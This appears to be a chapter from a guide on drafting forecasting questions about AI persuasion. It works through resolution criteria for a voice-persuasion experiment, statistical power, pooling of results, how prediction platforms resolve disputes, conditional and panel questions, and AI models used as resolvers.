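The writers of the OpenAI question could have prepared for the removal. They needed a rule for what triggers the fallback, a substitute test and an answer in case nobody runs that test. Simply applying the old definition of High would not have worked, since nobody could have agreed on what a country-wide change agent was. The following clause could have been part of the question from December 2024:

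> If OpenAI stops publishing persuasion ratings before December 31, 2025, or changes the definition of High, any rating of High or Critical that it has already published resolves the question Yes. If there is no such rating, the question resolves on randomized experiments that compare an OpenAI model released by December 31, 2025 with professional persuaders. It resolves Yes if an experiment made public by December 31, 2026 finds that the model's same-day attitude shift is at least 10 points larger than the professionals' on a 0-to-100 scale, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is above zero. Otherwise, it resolves No.

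The ten-point lead is a judgment about what High should have meant, since someone with the influence of a national leader should presumably beat an ordinary canvasser by a wide margin. The extra year allows for the long time studies take to publish.

This clause would have resolved No, based on the evidence from 2026. The AI's average lead over professional canvassers was well below ten points, even at the top of its confidence interval. The best model in the pool was Anthropic's, so an OpenAI model released by the end of 2025 is unlikely to have had a ten-point lead.

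The clause's drawback is that a No could also mean that nobody ran the experiment. The writers could have annulled the question in that case, but then it might have ended without an answer. They could also have asked separately whether OpenAI would stop publishing persuasion ratings before the end of 2025. That question would have resolved Yes in April, and readers could have used its forecasts to see how much of the main forecast depended on the company's reporting.

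## Drafting the resolution criteria, with a worked example

The worked example is an unsettled claim that, by the end of 2028, a preregistered experiment will show that AI speaking by voice changes attitudes more than paid professional persuaders do, with the difference still measurable at least 28 days later.

This is much more specific than Altman's post, but careful resolvers could still disagree about whether "the difference" means the AI's own effect or its lead over the professionals. The question below is about the lead, because researchers have already shown that an AI's own effect can last a month.

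### Checking whether the answer is already known

Before drafting, the writer should search for a study that already answers the question. As of early December 2026, none seems to, though several come close.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an experiment that directly compared spoken conversations with an AI to spoken conversations with another person. It involved over 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. The AI conversations shifted opinions 65% as much as the human ones did. A week later the AI's effect was 0.8%, and the card gives no matching figure for the humans. OpenAI doesn't describe those humans as professionals, and the one-week follow-up is too short.

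*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) followed people for much longer. Each month, a Chinese lender took a random tenth of its newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). AI callers handled half of these for the first five days, and human debt collectors handled the rest. By day 5, the AI had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the humans had. Humans then took over all the cases, and the gap fell to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely shrank over the next 11 months. The human collectors were professionals with performance pay, but the study measured repayment, which doesn't require a change of attitude, and the AI dates from around 2021.

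Two newer voice experiments had no human persuaders. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that compared male and female AI voices in live phone calls to about 4,300 Americans. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on feminism with 616 people in the UK, most of whom had spoken conversations with GPT-4o, and opinions were measured right afterwards. The paper describes the evidence comparing voice agents with people as sparse.

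The strongest evidence comes from typed conversation. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with debaters and canvassers, later added a follow-up survey. In September 2026, between about five and ten months after the typical conversation, AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders (95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.4). The claim would be close to settled if it did not include the words "by voice".

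The search should also cover public registries, such as the Open Science Framework, where researchers file their study plans. If a suitable study is already collecting data, the question is still usable, but the background text should mention the study.

### The AI and its listeners

The draft defines "by voice" as live speech in both directions, with no text or pictures, for the AI and the professionals alike. This excludes setups like a small audio test by Moore and colleagues, in which participants could speak but also saw a transcript, and no audio clip lasted more than 30 seconds. If an AI won under those conditions, forecasters who had said No could object that people had read its arguments. The definition also excludes recorded clips, which OpenAI tested alongside its conversations.

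The AI must generate its own replies, without a person writing or choosing them. Researchers can give it any synthetic voice except an imitation of someone the listener knows, because that would test impersonation. The choice of voice may still matter. According to *The Sound of Persuasion*, the lab's own summary of the phone experiment, female voices were penalized for taking positions that clashed with gender stereotypes.

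If a study includes several AI models, the criteria must specify which one counts. If six models are each exactly as persuasive as the professionals, the chance that at least one comes out significantly ahead by luck can be as high as 14%. The draft uses the average across models unless the preregistered plan names one as the main test.

The listeners can be any adults whom the researchers assign at random, including paid panel members, because the claim is about capability. Only the result for the full sample counts, because a forecaster who could choose a subgroup could often determine how the question resolves. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, found that AI's same-day lead was 8.7 points among listeners whose starting attitude was at the 25th percentile but 3.7 points among those at the 75th.

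Both groups must also have the same number of conversations, with the same time limit. Choi and colleagues note that human collectors made nearly one more call a day to borrowers than the AI did, which gave them extra chances to persuade.

It is harder to decide whether the question should require that listeners know they are talking to an AI. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 sales experiment in which AI callers did as well as proficient humans, but their success rate fell by 80% when they disclosed at the start that they were AI. Requiring disclosure would bring the question closer to honest use, while limiting it to undisclosed AI would make it a cleaner test of skill. Very few studies of either kind are likely by 2028, so the draft accepts both.

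### The professionals and their incentives

For this question, a professional is someone who has earned most of their income for at least a year by persuading people in live conversation. Canvassers, fundraisers and salespeople qualify, but an advertising copywriter doesn't. Without this clause, a researcher could pay a student for an afternoon and count the student as a professional.

The canvassers in the text experiments are a sensible model because they were well paid, competed for prizes and had a week to prepare. But they had no live practice before the test, whereas the elite debaters had an hour and a half, so the draft adds an hour of paid practice on the study's own calling system. This costs little and prevents the objection that the professionals were still learning the software.

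### Outcome, control and follow-up

The outcome is the listener's agreement with a statement, rated from 0 to 100. If the criteria said only "persuasion", one side could cite ratings and the other could cite petition signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments showed that the two measures can diverge.

Other scales need a conversion rule. Frantzi and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 10, on which a lead of 0.3 equals 3 points on a 100-point scale. Percentages of people, like those OpenAI reported for party preference, can't be converted this way, so they don't count.

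There must also be a control group that nobody tries to persuade. Its members might have a neutral conversation, as in the text experiments, or record their own views aloud, as in the feminism study.

The follow-up must use the same survey items as the first measurement, and at least 28 days must pass between the two for every participant in the analysis, since an average of 28 days would allow some people to answer after two weeks. At least 60% of each group must return, and the return rates may differ by no more than five percentage points. Otherwise, the AI might keep its lead only because participants who were unhappy with it skipped the second survey.

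Finally, the preregistered plan must include the follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their text experiments, but not the September survey. It is defensible either to count that as a preregistered experiment with a lasting lead or not to, so the criteria have to specify which. Requiring a plan for the follow-up is safer, because researchers who add a survey later already know the results of the first measurement.

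### How many people the study needs

Suppose AI leads by 4 points right after a spoken conversation, a bit less than its lead over canvassers in text. If 40% of that lead lasts, roughly the share of GPT-4o's effect that remained after a month in the UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the gap at follow-up is 1.6 points. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

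The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the gap. The 2 is there because the averages of both groups are uncertain. SD is the standard deviation of individual changes. If it is 20 points:

n = 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 2.56 = 2,450

Detecting the same-day lead of 4 points takes 392 people per group. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so detecting a lead that has shrunk to 40% of its original size takes 6.25 times as many people.

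A study with 500 people per group has an 88% chance of detecting the lead on the day but only about a 24% chance of detecting what remains a month later. If it did detect the remaining effect, its estimate would be too high, because with so few people only an estimate of about 2.5 points or more is statistically significant.

These figures are probably optimistic. If 70% of people return, each group has to start with 3,500 people to end with 2,450. If the standard deviation is 25 points, as in earlier examples, the 2,450 rises to about 3,830. The 40% is also the share of the AI's own effect that lasted, and its lead over humans could fade faster. If 40% of an 11-point AI effect lasts and 50% of a 7-point human effect does, the lead falls from 4 points to 0.9, and detecting it takes about 7,700 people per group.

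Professionals are the main expense. At ten minutes each, 3,500 conversations take about 583 hours. At the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, that costs roughly £82,000, excluding pay for time spent waiting between calls.

The draft requires at least 1,000 people in each group at follow-up. Moore and colleagues' audio group had just 24 people and still showed a clear effect compared with a control, so without a minimum, a very small study could decide the question. But a minimum of 2,450 might exclude every study that anyone runs, since the text experiments aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group. A study with 1,000 people in each group has about a 43% chance of detecting a 1.6-point lead.

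### Conversations led by the same person

The formula assumes that every conversation is independent. In the AI-versus-human comparison they aren't, because one professional leads many of them and brings the same voice, skill and favourite arguments to each. If a single canvasser held all 2,450 conversations, the study would measure that canvasser's effect precisely but provide little evidence about canvassers in general.

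The uncertainty in the professionals' average has two parts:

variance = (spread between persuaders)² / number of persuaders + SD² / number of listeners

More listeners shrink only the second part. The table shows how many listeners each group needs for 80% power to detect a 1.6-point lead.

| Spread between persuaders (standard deviation) | With 20 professionals | With 50 professionals |
|---|---|---|
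| 0 points | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| 0.7 points | 2,650 | 2,530 |
| 1.5 points | 3,740 | 2,840 |
| 2.5 points | 57,000 | 3,970 |
| 3 points | No number is enough | 5,460 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a spread of about 0.7 points across the human groups in their first two studies. If that holds for voice, using 20 professionals adds only about 200 listeners per group. But the estimate comes from typed messages and same-day ratings. People may differ more when they speak, since some have a warm manner that doesn't come through in typing, but any differences should shrink over a month.

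The draft requires at least 15 professionals, and the text study, with 19 canvassers, would have met that minimum. It also requires an analysis that accounts for differences between persuaders, as Hackenburg and colleagues' does, so that a study with few professionals who vary a lot gets an appropriately wide confidence interval.

### How large a lead counts

"Moves attitudes more" could mean that the estimated lead is above zero, that its whole 95% confidence interval is above zero, or that the whole interval is above a minimum meaningful lead. The table shows the chance that the question resolves Yes under each rule, using one point as the minimum and ignoring differences between persuaders.

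| True lead and people per group | Estimate above zero | Interval above zero | Interval above 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead, 2,450 people | 50% | 2.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.6 points, 500 people | 90% | 24% | 7% |
| 1.6 points, 2,450 people | Over 99% | 80% | 18% |
| 0.5 points, 20,000 people | 99% | 71% | Under 0.1% |

Requiring only a positive estimate is too lenient, since a study would meet that requirement half the time even if there were no lead. Requiring the interval to be above zero fixes that, but a big enough study would resolve the question Yes on a lead of half a point, which hardly anyone would call better persuasion. Requiring the interval to be above one point rules out trivial leads but is too strict for the studies we can expect. If the true lead is 1.6 points, a study needs about 17,400 people per group for an 80% chance of passing.

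The draft combines two of the rules by requiring the interval to be above zero and the estimate to be at least one point. With 2,450 people per group, the estimate has to reach about 1.1 points before the interval is above zero, so the one-point minimum has no effect. In the 20,000-person example, the minimum cuts the chance of a Yes from 71% to under 1%. The choice of one point is a judgment, and a writer who cares only about large effects could reasonably choose three.

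### Publication, versions and missing evidence

Bosse and colleagues instruct their question-writing AI to give a start date and a deadline, both with a time zone. Here the results must first become public between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028, UTC. The start date prevents someone from reopening the question with an obscure paper from 2026.

A public preprint counts, because journals can take a year or more to publish. The resolver should use the estimate in the paper, not one from a press release or news article.

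Papers change, as the text study did between June and November 2026, so the draft uses the version that is public at the deadline and excludes any study retracted by then.

Bosse and colleagues also warn against relying on a one-off report that may never appear. This question has to rely on one because nobody publishes an annual survey of voice persuasion. The draft resolves No if no eligible study appears, which fits a title about whether an experiment will show something. As with the fallback clause for the OpenAI question, a No could then mean that nobody ran the experiment, so the resolver should record the reason. A separate conditional question, annulled if no eligible study appears, would isolate the question of AI's ability.

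Someone still has to establish that no such study exists. In Bosse and colleagues' experiment, AI resolvers got a question about additions to a US sanctions list wrong because they treated a lack of search results as proof that nothing had happened. An experiment on voice persuasion could be just as easy to miss. The criteria should therefore list where to search and set a deadline for forecasters to submit studies. If nothing turns up, the question resolves No, even if a paper surfaces years later.

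### Testing the draft on invented results

Imagining awkward results is an easy way to find gaps in criteria. Each of the five invented studies below has enough participants and professionals and satisfies every clause so far.

| Study | AI's lead at follow-up (95% interval) | Complication | Resolution under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 points (0.7 to 3.1) | None | Yes |
| B | −0.6 points (−1.7 to 0.5) | Appears in the same year as A | Yes, because of A |
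| C | 1.7 points (0.4 to 3.0) at 30 days | Lead of 0.3 (−1.0 to 1.6) at 90 days | Unclear |
| D | 2.2 points (1.0 to 3.4) | AI's effect compared with the control is −0.1 (−1.3 to 1.1) | Yes |
| E | 1.5 points (0.3 to 2.7) | A correction in February 2029 lowers this to 1.0 (−0.2 to 2.2) | Yes |

The draft handles study A correctly when it is the only one, but fails when A and B both exist. It requires only that "an experiment" show a lead, so A alone resolves the question and B's result has no effect. If ten such studies appeared and AI had no real lead, there would be a 22% chance that at least one resolved the question Yes by luck.

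Letting the latest study decide would reward whoever publishes last, and a majority vote can't separate two studies. It is better to average the results and give more weight to the more precise ones. The standard error of each estimate is the width of its interval divided by 3.92, and its weight is one divided by the standard error squared. For A and B:

- A has a standard error of 0.61 and a weight of 2.67.
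- B has a standard error of 0.56 and a weight of 3.17.
- The combined lead is (2.67 × 1.9 − 3.17 × 0.6) / 5.84 = 0.5 points.
- Its standard error is 1 / √5.84 = 0.41, so the interval runs from −0.3 to 1.4.

The revised question resolves No. This method, called fixed-effect pooling, doesn't account for the possibility that AI really is better in one setting and worse in another. More elaborate methods do, but they work poorly with two or three studies, and a resolver can do fixed-effect pooling on a calculator. With pooling, the question can't resolve Yes early, because a later study could change the average.

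Study C has two follow-ups that satisfy "at least 28 days". The revised clause uses the earliest one in the preregistered plan, so the question resolves Yes for Study C. A forecaster who cares about results at three months should ask a separate question, since few studies will last that long.

In study D, AI beat the professionals by 2.2 points, but only because the professionals moved people away from the position they were arguing for. The AI's listeners ended up where they would have been without any conversation. The draft criteria required a control group but didn't use it to decide the resolution. The revised criteria also require the interval for the AI's effect relative to the control group to be wholly above zero, so D resolves No.

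Under the version clause, a resolver working in March 2029 would have to answer Yes for Study E based on figures that the researchers had already corrected. The revised question therefore has a separate resolution date of March 31, 2029. Corrections and retractions count until then, but new studies don't. E's corrected interval includes zero, so E resolves No. Three months won't be long enough for every correction. The one to Salvi and colleagues' GPT-4 debate experiment came the year after publication. But forecasters need to know when their scores are final.

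### The finished question

> **Will experiments published by the end of 2028 show that AI speaking by voice has a larger lasting effect on attitudes than paid professional persuaders?**
>
> By December 5, 2026, AI had out-persuaded professional canvassers in typed conversation. A follow-up survey, which the researchers had not preregistered, found AI still ahead of human persuaders months later. No known experiment had compared AI with professionals by voice and measured attitudes at least 28 days later.
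>
> This question resolves Yes if the eligible experiments, combined under clause 11, meet both of these conditions at follow-up:
>
> - AI's lead over the professionals is at least 1.0 point on a 0-to-100 scale, and its 95% confidence interval is wholly above zero.
> - AI's effect compared with the control group has a 95% confidence interval wholly above zero.
>
> Otherwise it resolves No. An experiment is eligible if it satisfies clauses 1 to 10.
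>
> 1. **AI system.** An AI model produces every reply, and no person writes or selects its words. It does not imitate the voice of anyone the listener knows. If the experiment includes several models, the average across them counts, unless the preregistered plan names one as the main test.
> 2. **Conversation.** The AI and the professionals each speak live with one listener at a time, who can reply by voice. Neither side uses text or images. Both have the same time limit and number of conversations per listener. Listeners need not know whether they are talking to an AI.
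> 3. **Participants.** The researchers randomly assign adults to the AI, the professionals or the control group. Only results for the full sample count.
> 4. **Professionals.** At least 15 professionals take part, each of whom has earned most of their income for at least 12 months by persuading people in live conversation. They receive at least their usual hourly pay, one hour of paid practice on the study's system, and the topics at least seven days in advance. The best performer wins at least £500 or the equivalent.
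> 5. **Outcome.** Participants rate their agreement with one or more statements that the plan names as the main outcome. The resolver converts other numerical rating scales to 0 to 100 in proportion. Votes, purchases, donations and percentages of people do not count.
> 6. **Control.** Members of the control group have no conversation or take part in an activity that does not argue for or against the statements.
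> 7. **Follow-up.** Participants answer the same items at least 28 days after their last conversation. At least 60% of each group returns, and the return rates of any two groups differ by no more than five percentage points. If there are several such follow-ups, the earliest one in the plan counts.
> 8. **Sample and analysis.** At least 1,000 people in the AI group and 1,000 in the professionals' group complete the follow-up. The analysis allows for differences between individual professionals.
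> 9. **Preregistration and ethics.** Before recruitment begins, the researchers file a dated plan that includes the follow-up and its main analysis, and an ethics board at a university, hospital or public body approves the study. The researchers follow the board's conditions.
> 10. **Publication.** A full paper or preprint with the necessary estimates and intervals first becomes public between 00:00 UTC on January 1, 2027 and 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2028. If the paper omits an interval, the resolver may calculate it from data that the researchers have made public.
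> 11. **Several experiments.** The resolver averages the estimates from all eligible experiments, weighting each by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. If two papers report the same participants, they count as one experiment, and the more recent paper supplies the figures.
> 12. **Versions and retractions.** The resolver uses the latest version public at 23:59 UTC on March 31, 2029. If the preregistered analysis and another analysis disagree, the preregistered one counts. An experiment does not count if, by that time, the researchers have withdrawn it or a journal has retracted it or published an expression of concern about it. Later changes do not affect the resolution.
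> 13. **Missing evidence.** The resolver searches Google Scholar, arXiv, PsyArXiv, SSRN and the Open Science Framework, and considers any study that a forecaster submits by January 31, 2029. If no study is eligible, the question resolves No, and the resolver gives that as the reason.

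## Choosing a platform, a resolver and incentives

Someone will have to apply the finished voice question's thirteen clauses in early 2029, and until then other people will have to find the question worth forecasting. Both depend on where the writer posts it.

### Who decides, and how disputes end

Metaculus administrators resolve questions on the platform. For the few that might be in the top 1% by impact, Metaculus uses a Resolution Council, a named person or group with the authority to decide. If a resolution source disappears, the administrators look for an equivalent or annul the question, unless the question's text specifies otherwise. They can also correct a resolution that turns out to be wrong.

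Manifold uses play money, and the person who creates a market usually resolves it. This makes Manifold the easiest place to ask an unusual question, but traders depend on a stranger's judgment and honesty.

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges. Traders buy shares that pay $1 if an answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% probability. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the company itself checks the source named in the contract and applies the contract's terms, usually within hours. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* explains that a committee of Kalshi's board can make a binding decision in a dispute. If Kalshi considers a market unresolvable, it can settle it at the last traded price. This differs from annulment because someone who bought at 20 cents and sees trading stop at 60 triples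 their money, even though nobody has established the answer.

Kalshi settled a 2026 market on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's supreme leader in a similar way. Under the terms, which InGame quotes, traders would get the last price before his death instead of $1 if he left solely because he died. The clause kept the market from becoming a bet on assassination. Traders had put about $21.7 million through the market by the time he died. The settlement caused a backlash even though the terms were explicit, which can happen when traders read only the title. Kalshi then moved to write the death rule into its general rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

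Polymarket lets anyone propose an answer by putting up a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the market resolves. An objection requires an equal bond and starts a second round. A second objection sends the question to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who debate for a day or two and then vote, so a disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. The Astral Codex Ten column *Mantic Monday* explains that voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter has a reason to guess how the others will vote. The true answer is usually the obvious guess. Polymarket can also publish "additional context" about the rules, and Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA* says voters usually treat it as authoritative.

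Two hours is enough time to check a football score, but for the voice question, an objector would have to notice the proposal, read a paper and work through thirteen clauses in that time.

Even a question about a simple fact can end in a disputed resolution. In 2026, a Polymarket contract asked whether Strategy, a company known for accumulating bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 and disclosed the sale on June 1. Polymarket added a clarification that, according to two traders, effectively required public confirmation by the deadline, and the token holders voted No. The traders sued in July for $1 per share, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Coin360 reports that the June contract resolved Yes because of the same sale.

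A persuasion study could easily cause the same argument, since researchers might finish an experiment in November 2028 and post the paper in January 2029. The voice question avoids this by using only the publication date.

*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement between the US and Iran was a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine token holders controlled half the votes that would decide it. The word "lasting" would cause the same trouble in a question about persuasion unless the criteria replaced it with a number of days.

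*Mantic Monday* reasonably argues that these exchanges shouldn't be judged by their worst cases. Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand, so a few are bound to go wrong, and most of the famous disputes were honest disagreements about ambiguous rules. But a large share of those markets are about sports, and a question about persuasion is more like the Iran market than a match result.

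### Whether anyone will bother

In early 2026, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to *Mantic Monday*. The column lists questions that important disagreements depend on, such as whether AI will be misaligned, and notes that many are long, conditional or hard to resolve. Exchanges could work on those problems, but they have less incentive to because sports betting already makes them plenty of money.

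Questions that take years to resolve are also a poor use of a trader's money. Suppose a share in the voice question costs 50 cents and a trader correctly believes that the chance of a Yes is 55%. The expected profit is 10%, but the money is tied up until the end of March 2029, so the return is about 4% a year. A savings account might pay as much with no risk, and the same advantage on a football match would earn an expected 10% in an evening. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on the stake, but the trader still has to read thirteen clauses and may find few people to trade with.

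Metaculus doesn't tie up forecasters' money, but their time is still limited. Only 11 people had forecast its question about OpenAI's persuasion rating by February 2025. Tournaments with cash prizes give people a reason to spend longer. An expert panel is even better for getting forecasts, because its members answer whatever questions the organizers send them.

| Venue | Who resolves | How a dispute ends | If the rules don't give an answer | Effort on a long, obscure question |
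|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Administrators, or a named council | Administrators decide | Ambiguous or Annulled, with no scores | Low without prizes |
| Manifold | Usually the market's creator | Creator decides, though moderators can step in | N/A, which cancels the trades | High only if users enjoy it |
| Kalshi | Company staff | Committee of the board | Last traded price, or a value the committee sets | Low |
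| Polymarket | Anyone proposes an answer | Vote of token holders | Company clarification, then a vote | Low |
| Expert panel | The organizers, or a later panel | Organizers decide | Organizers can drop the question | Fairly high |

The ratings in the last column are rough judgments. For the voice question, they favor a Metaculus tournament or a panel over an exchange.

### The market that tried to persuade its creator

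One persuasion question did attract many participants. In 2025, Manifold's social media account asked Eliezer Yudkowsky how to measure superhuman persuasion. He jokingly suggested a market that someone would have to resolve No unless an AI persuaded them to resolve it Yes. To get a human benchmark, the writer of Manifold's newsletter created a version for June in which the site's users took the AI's place.

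The rules allowed any method of persuasion except threats of violence or other crimes. The writer promised to "try very hard to resolve this market NO" but admitted to being fallible, and said that any bribes would probably become public. A couple of hundred people traded on the market.

Traders first argued about which answer would be more fun, more educational or better for the world. Then some threatened to give the writer bad ratings on the site. The writer announced a policy of not negotiating with terrorists. Offers of play money didn't work either, because the writer already had plenty. Traders then made stranger threats, saying that if the market resolved No, they would publish dangerous information, eat large amounts of meat to spite vegans, or donate to the politician Marjorie Taylor Greene's re-election campaign. One threatened to cut off his own toes. Others offered cat pictures,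 a huge game of hide-and-seek at a conference, and supplies for an orphanage in Vietnam.

A user called Tony posted long daily messages that alternated between aggression and conciliation, and once reported that one of his lizards was ill. The writer met him at a forecasting meetup and found him pleasant. Tony's side bet with his son about the market was one of the most persuasive parts of his campaign.

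Many Manifold users care about effective charities, and the writer had conceded that $10,000 in donations that nobody would otherwise have made would certainly be enough. On the last day, several users pledged large sums, and Tony argued that the resolution would become part of his family's lore. The writer, who was short of sleep, woke to many notifications and resolved the market Yes. The pledges came to about $4,000, and the donors honored the large ones. The writer guessed that about half of the money might have gone to charity anyway.

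The writer would initially have put an 80% chance on the question resolving No. The writer later concluded that persuasion provokes counter-persuasion, that it is too slow and complex to measure easily with a benchmark, and that no current AI was superhuman at it.

Commenters thought the market supported very little of this. One said the writer's price was low and the $4,000 was the only serious offer. The commenter argued that we can't learn much about persuasion from an experiment whose result $4,000 can buy, and that a more stubborn creator would have drawn different conclusions. The same person pointed out that the experiment had nothing to do with what AI can do, and that an AI with $10,000 could probably have bribed the writer too. Another noted that the two sides had been free to sabotage each other, so the market didn't measure how well one person can persuade another.

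The writer accepted some of this. The writer could have turned off notifications and resolved No at the end of the month, but that would have made the exercise pointless. The writer also asked who deserves the credit when an AI bribes someone with money that a researcher gave it, and suggested comparing by cost. If an AI could get the same result with $30 of computing and a piece of string in the mail, that would be some evidence of superhuman persuasion.

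The commenters have the better of the argument, and their point applies to any market in which the resolver is also the target. Roughly speaking, the creator resolves Yes when:

offers for Yes − offers for No + effect of the arguments > cost of breaking the promise

A Yes shows only that the left side was larger. Suppose the extra donations were worth $2,000 to the writer. The market would resolve Yes if breaking the promise felt like a loss of $1,500, because the money would be enough without any arguments. It would also resolve Yes if breaking the promise felt like a loss of $5,000 and Tony's messages, the guilt and the appeal of a good story were together worth at least another $3,000.

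The first two terms also grow with the market. On a real-money exchange, people holding 50,000 Yes shares could profitably offer the resolver almost $50,000, and people holding No shares could make similar offers. The price would then mostly forecast which side would pay more. A writer who wants to measure persuasion should keep the resolver separate from the people being persuaded, use many randomly assigned targets who don't know about the market, and either ban payments or give every persuader the same budget.

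### Separating a failed test from no test

The voice question resolves No if AI fails to beat professionals, but also if nobody runs the experiment. A conditional question avoids mixing these two outcomes because it is void unless an eligible study appears.

Metaculus builds these from two existing yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. The parent here would be "Will an eligible voice experiment appear by the end of 2028?" and the child would be the voice question. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. If no study appears, Metaculus annuls the first forecast and scores only the second. (The second isn't interesting here, since without an eligible study the voice question has to resolve No.)

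One drawback is that forecasters may never get a score for their work. Another is that the condition itself carries information, because researchers are more likely to run an expensive experiment if a pilot went well. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | AI really is better by voice | AI is not better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is true | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that researchers run the study | 40% | 10% |
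| Chance that the study finds a lead | 80% | 5% |

A study appears in 25% of cases, and in 65% of those it finds a lead. If someone commissioned the study regardless of how promising it looked, it would find a lead only 42.5% of the time. The correct answer to the conditional question is therefore 65%, but a reader who takes that as the chance that a newly commissioned study will find a lead overestimates it by 22.5 points.

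*Mantic Monday* illustrates the same problem with markets on how the economy will do if each party wins an election. In its example, one party's policies always produce three percentage points more growth, but the markets show a gap of only 1.4 points, because an oil discovery would help both the economy and the other party's chances of winning. The column proposes a second set of markets on what the first set's prices will be the day before the election, when everyone will know about the oil. For an experiment, a simpler remedy is for a funder to decide by lottery whether to pay for it, so that the decision to run it carries no information about the result.

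The alternative to a conditional question is a question with three outcomes: an eligible study finds the lead, an eligible study doesn't find it, or there is no eligible study. Metaculus' multiple-choice format suits this, since exactly one option comes true and the probabilities add up to 100%. With the numbers above, a forecaster would answer about 16%, 9% and 75%. A reader can then calculate the conditional forecast as 16 / (16 + 9) = 64%. The gap from 65% is due to rounding.

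Every forecast in this format gets a score, and nobody can mistake "never tested" for "tested and failed". But forecasters may not think hard about small probabilities. Lowering the 16% to 12%, which looks like a minor change, reduces the conditional answer from 64% to 57%.

### Paying for the study and betting on it

A funder can remove most of that 75% by paying for the experiment. Hiring the professionals for a well-powered voice study would cost about £82,000 at the canvassers' hourly rate, before other costs. That is a lot for one question, but if nobody runs the experiment, prize money mostly pays people to forecast researchers' plans.

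Before the question opens, the funder should announce the funding, the research team, the preregistered plan and a date by which the team will publish its results, whatever they are. If an AI company pays for the study, it shouldn't be able to stop publication. Forecasts can also help a funder choose between proposals. An experiment is probably less useful if forecasters already give one result a 97% chance than if they give it 50%.

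Once a study has a plan and a date, people can bet on its result before anyone has seen it. Social scientists have tried this with replication markets, in which researchers trade on whether a published finding will hold up when another team repeats the experiment. Across four projects covering 103 findings, the final price was on the right side of 50% about 73% of the time. Roughly half of the findings replicated, so always predicting the same outcome would have been right about half the time. Surveys of the researchers were nearly as accurate as the market prices.

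That decent record suggests that a scored survey would do if a market is too much trouble. But traders in a replication market can read the original paper, and a weak original result is a useful sign that the replication may fail. Nobody has published a first version of the voice experiment, so forecasters would have to reason from typed conversations and studies with no professionals. They would probably do somewhat worse than 73%.

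### Asking what a panel will say

When a claim about persuasion can't be reduced to one experiment, a writer can ask what a group of experts will conclude at a later date. For example, "superhumanly persuasive" fails the clairvoyance test, so a writer could replace it with "at least seven of these ten people will call AI superhumanly persuasive in a vote on December 1, 2028." This version passes because the clairvoyant knows every vote.

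Readers may mistake a forecast of how a panel will vote for a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. In 2025 it gave the panel three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that point, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

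Two readers objected that these are different things. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute scored answers by squared error, which makes 36% the panelist's best answer. If it had scored them by absolute error, the best answer would have been the median, 20%. So the same belief can lead to an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule. At least one forecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably misread it too, since the scenarios ran to more than three pages.

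The institute changed the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about votes, which anyone can count, because nobody will be able to score a direct question about "rapid progress" if people still disagree about it in 2030. One of the researchers also argued that the method works even with a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because that person can still accurately predict what everyone else will say.

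The defense works for measuring forecasting skill, but it doesn't make the 23% a probability. One of the critics suggested first asking for the panelist's own view, unscored, and then for a scored prediction about the panel. A question about persuasion should do the same. It should also ask for the probability that a specified majority will agree, instead of the percentage who will, so that the answer is at least a probability.

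### AI programs as resolvers

An AI resolver costs very little and has no shares in the market. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of Gemini 3 Pro research each of their 1,499 questions, and used Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker on the 131 where the copies disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the resolutions and found four errors: one Yes that should have been No, one No that should have been Yes, and two answers to questions that should have been annulled. From this the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

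The missed annulments are the more worrying errors for a question about persuasion. The expert found only three questions that needed annulling, and the system missed two of them. The Gemini copies would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. They tended to rely on snippets in search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. A resolver that does this could count a press release about a voice experiment when the criteria require a full paper.

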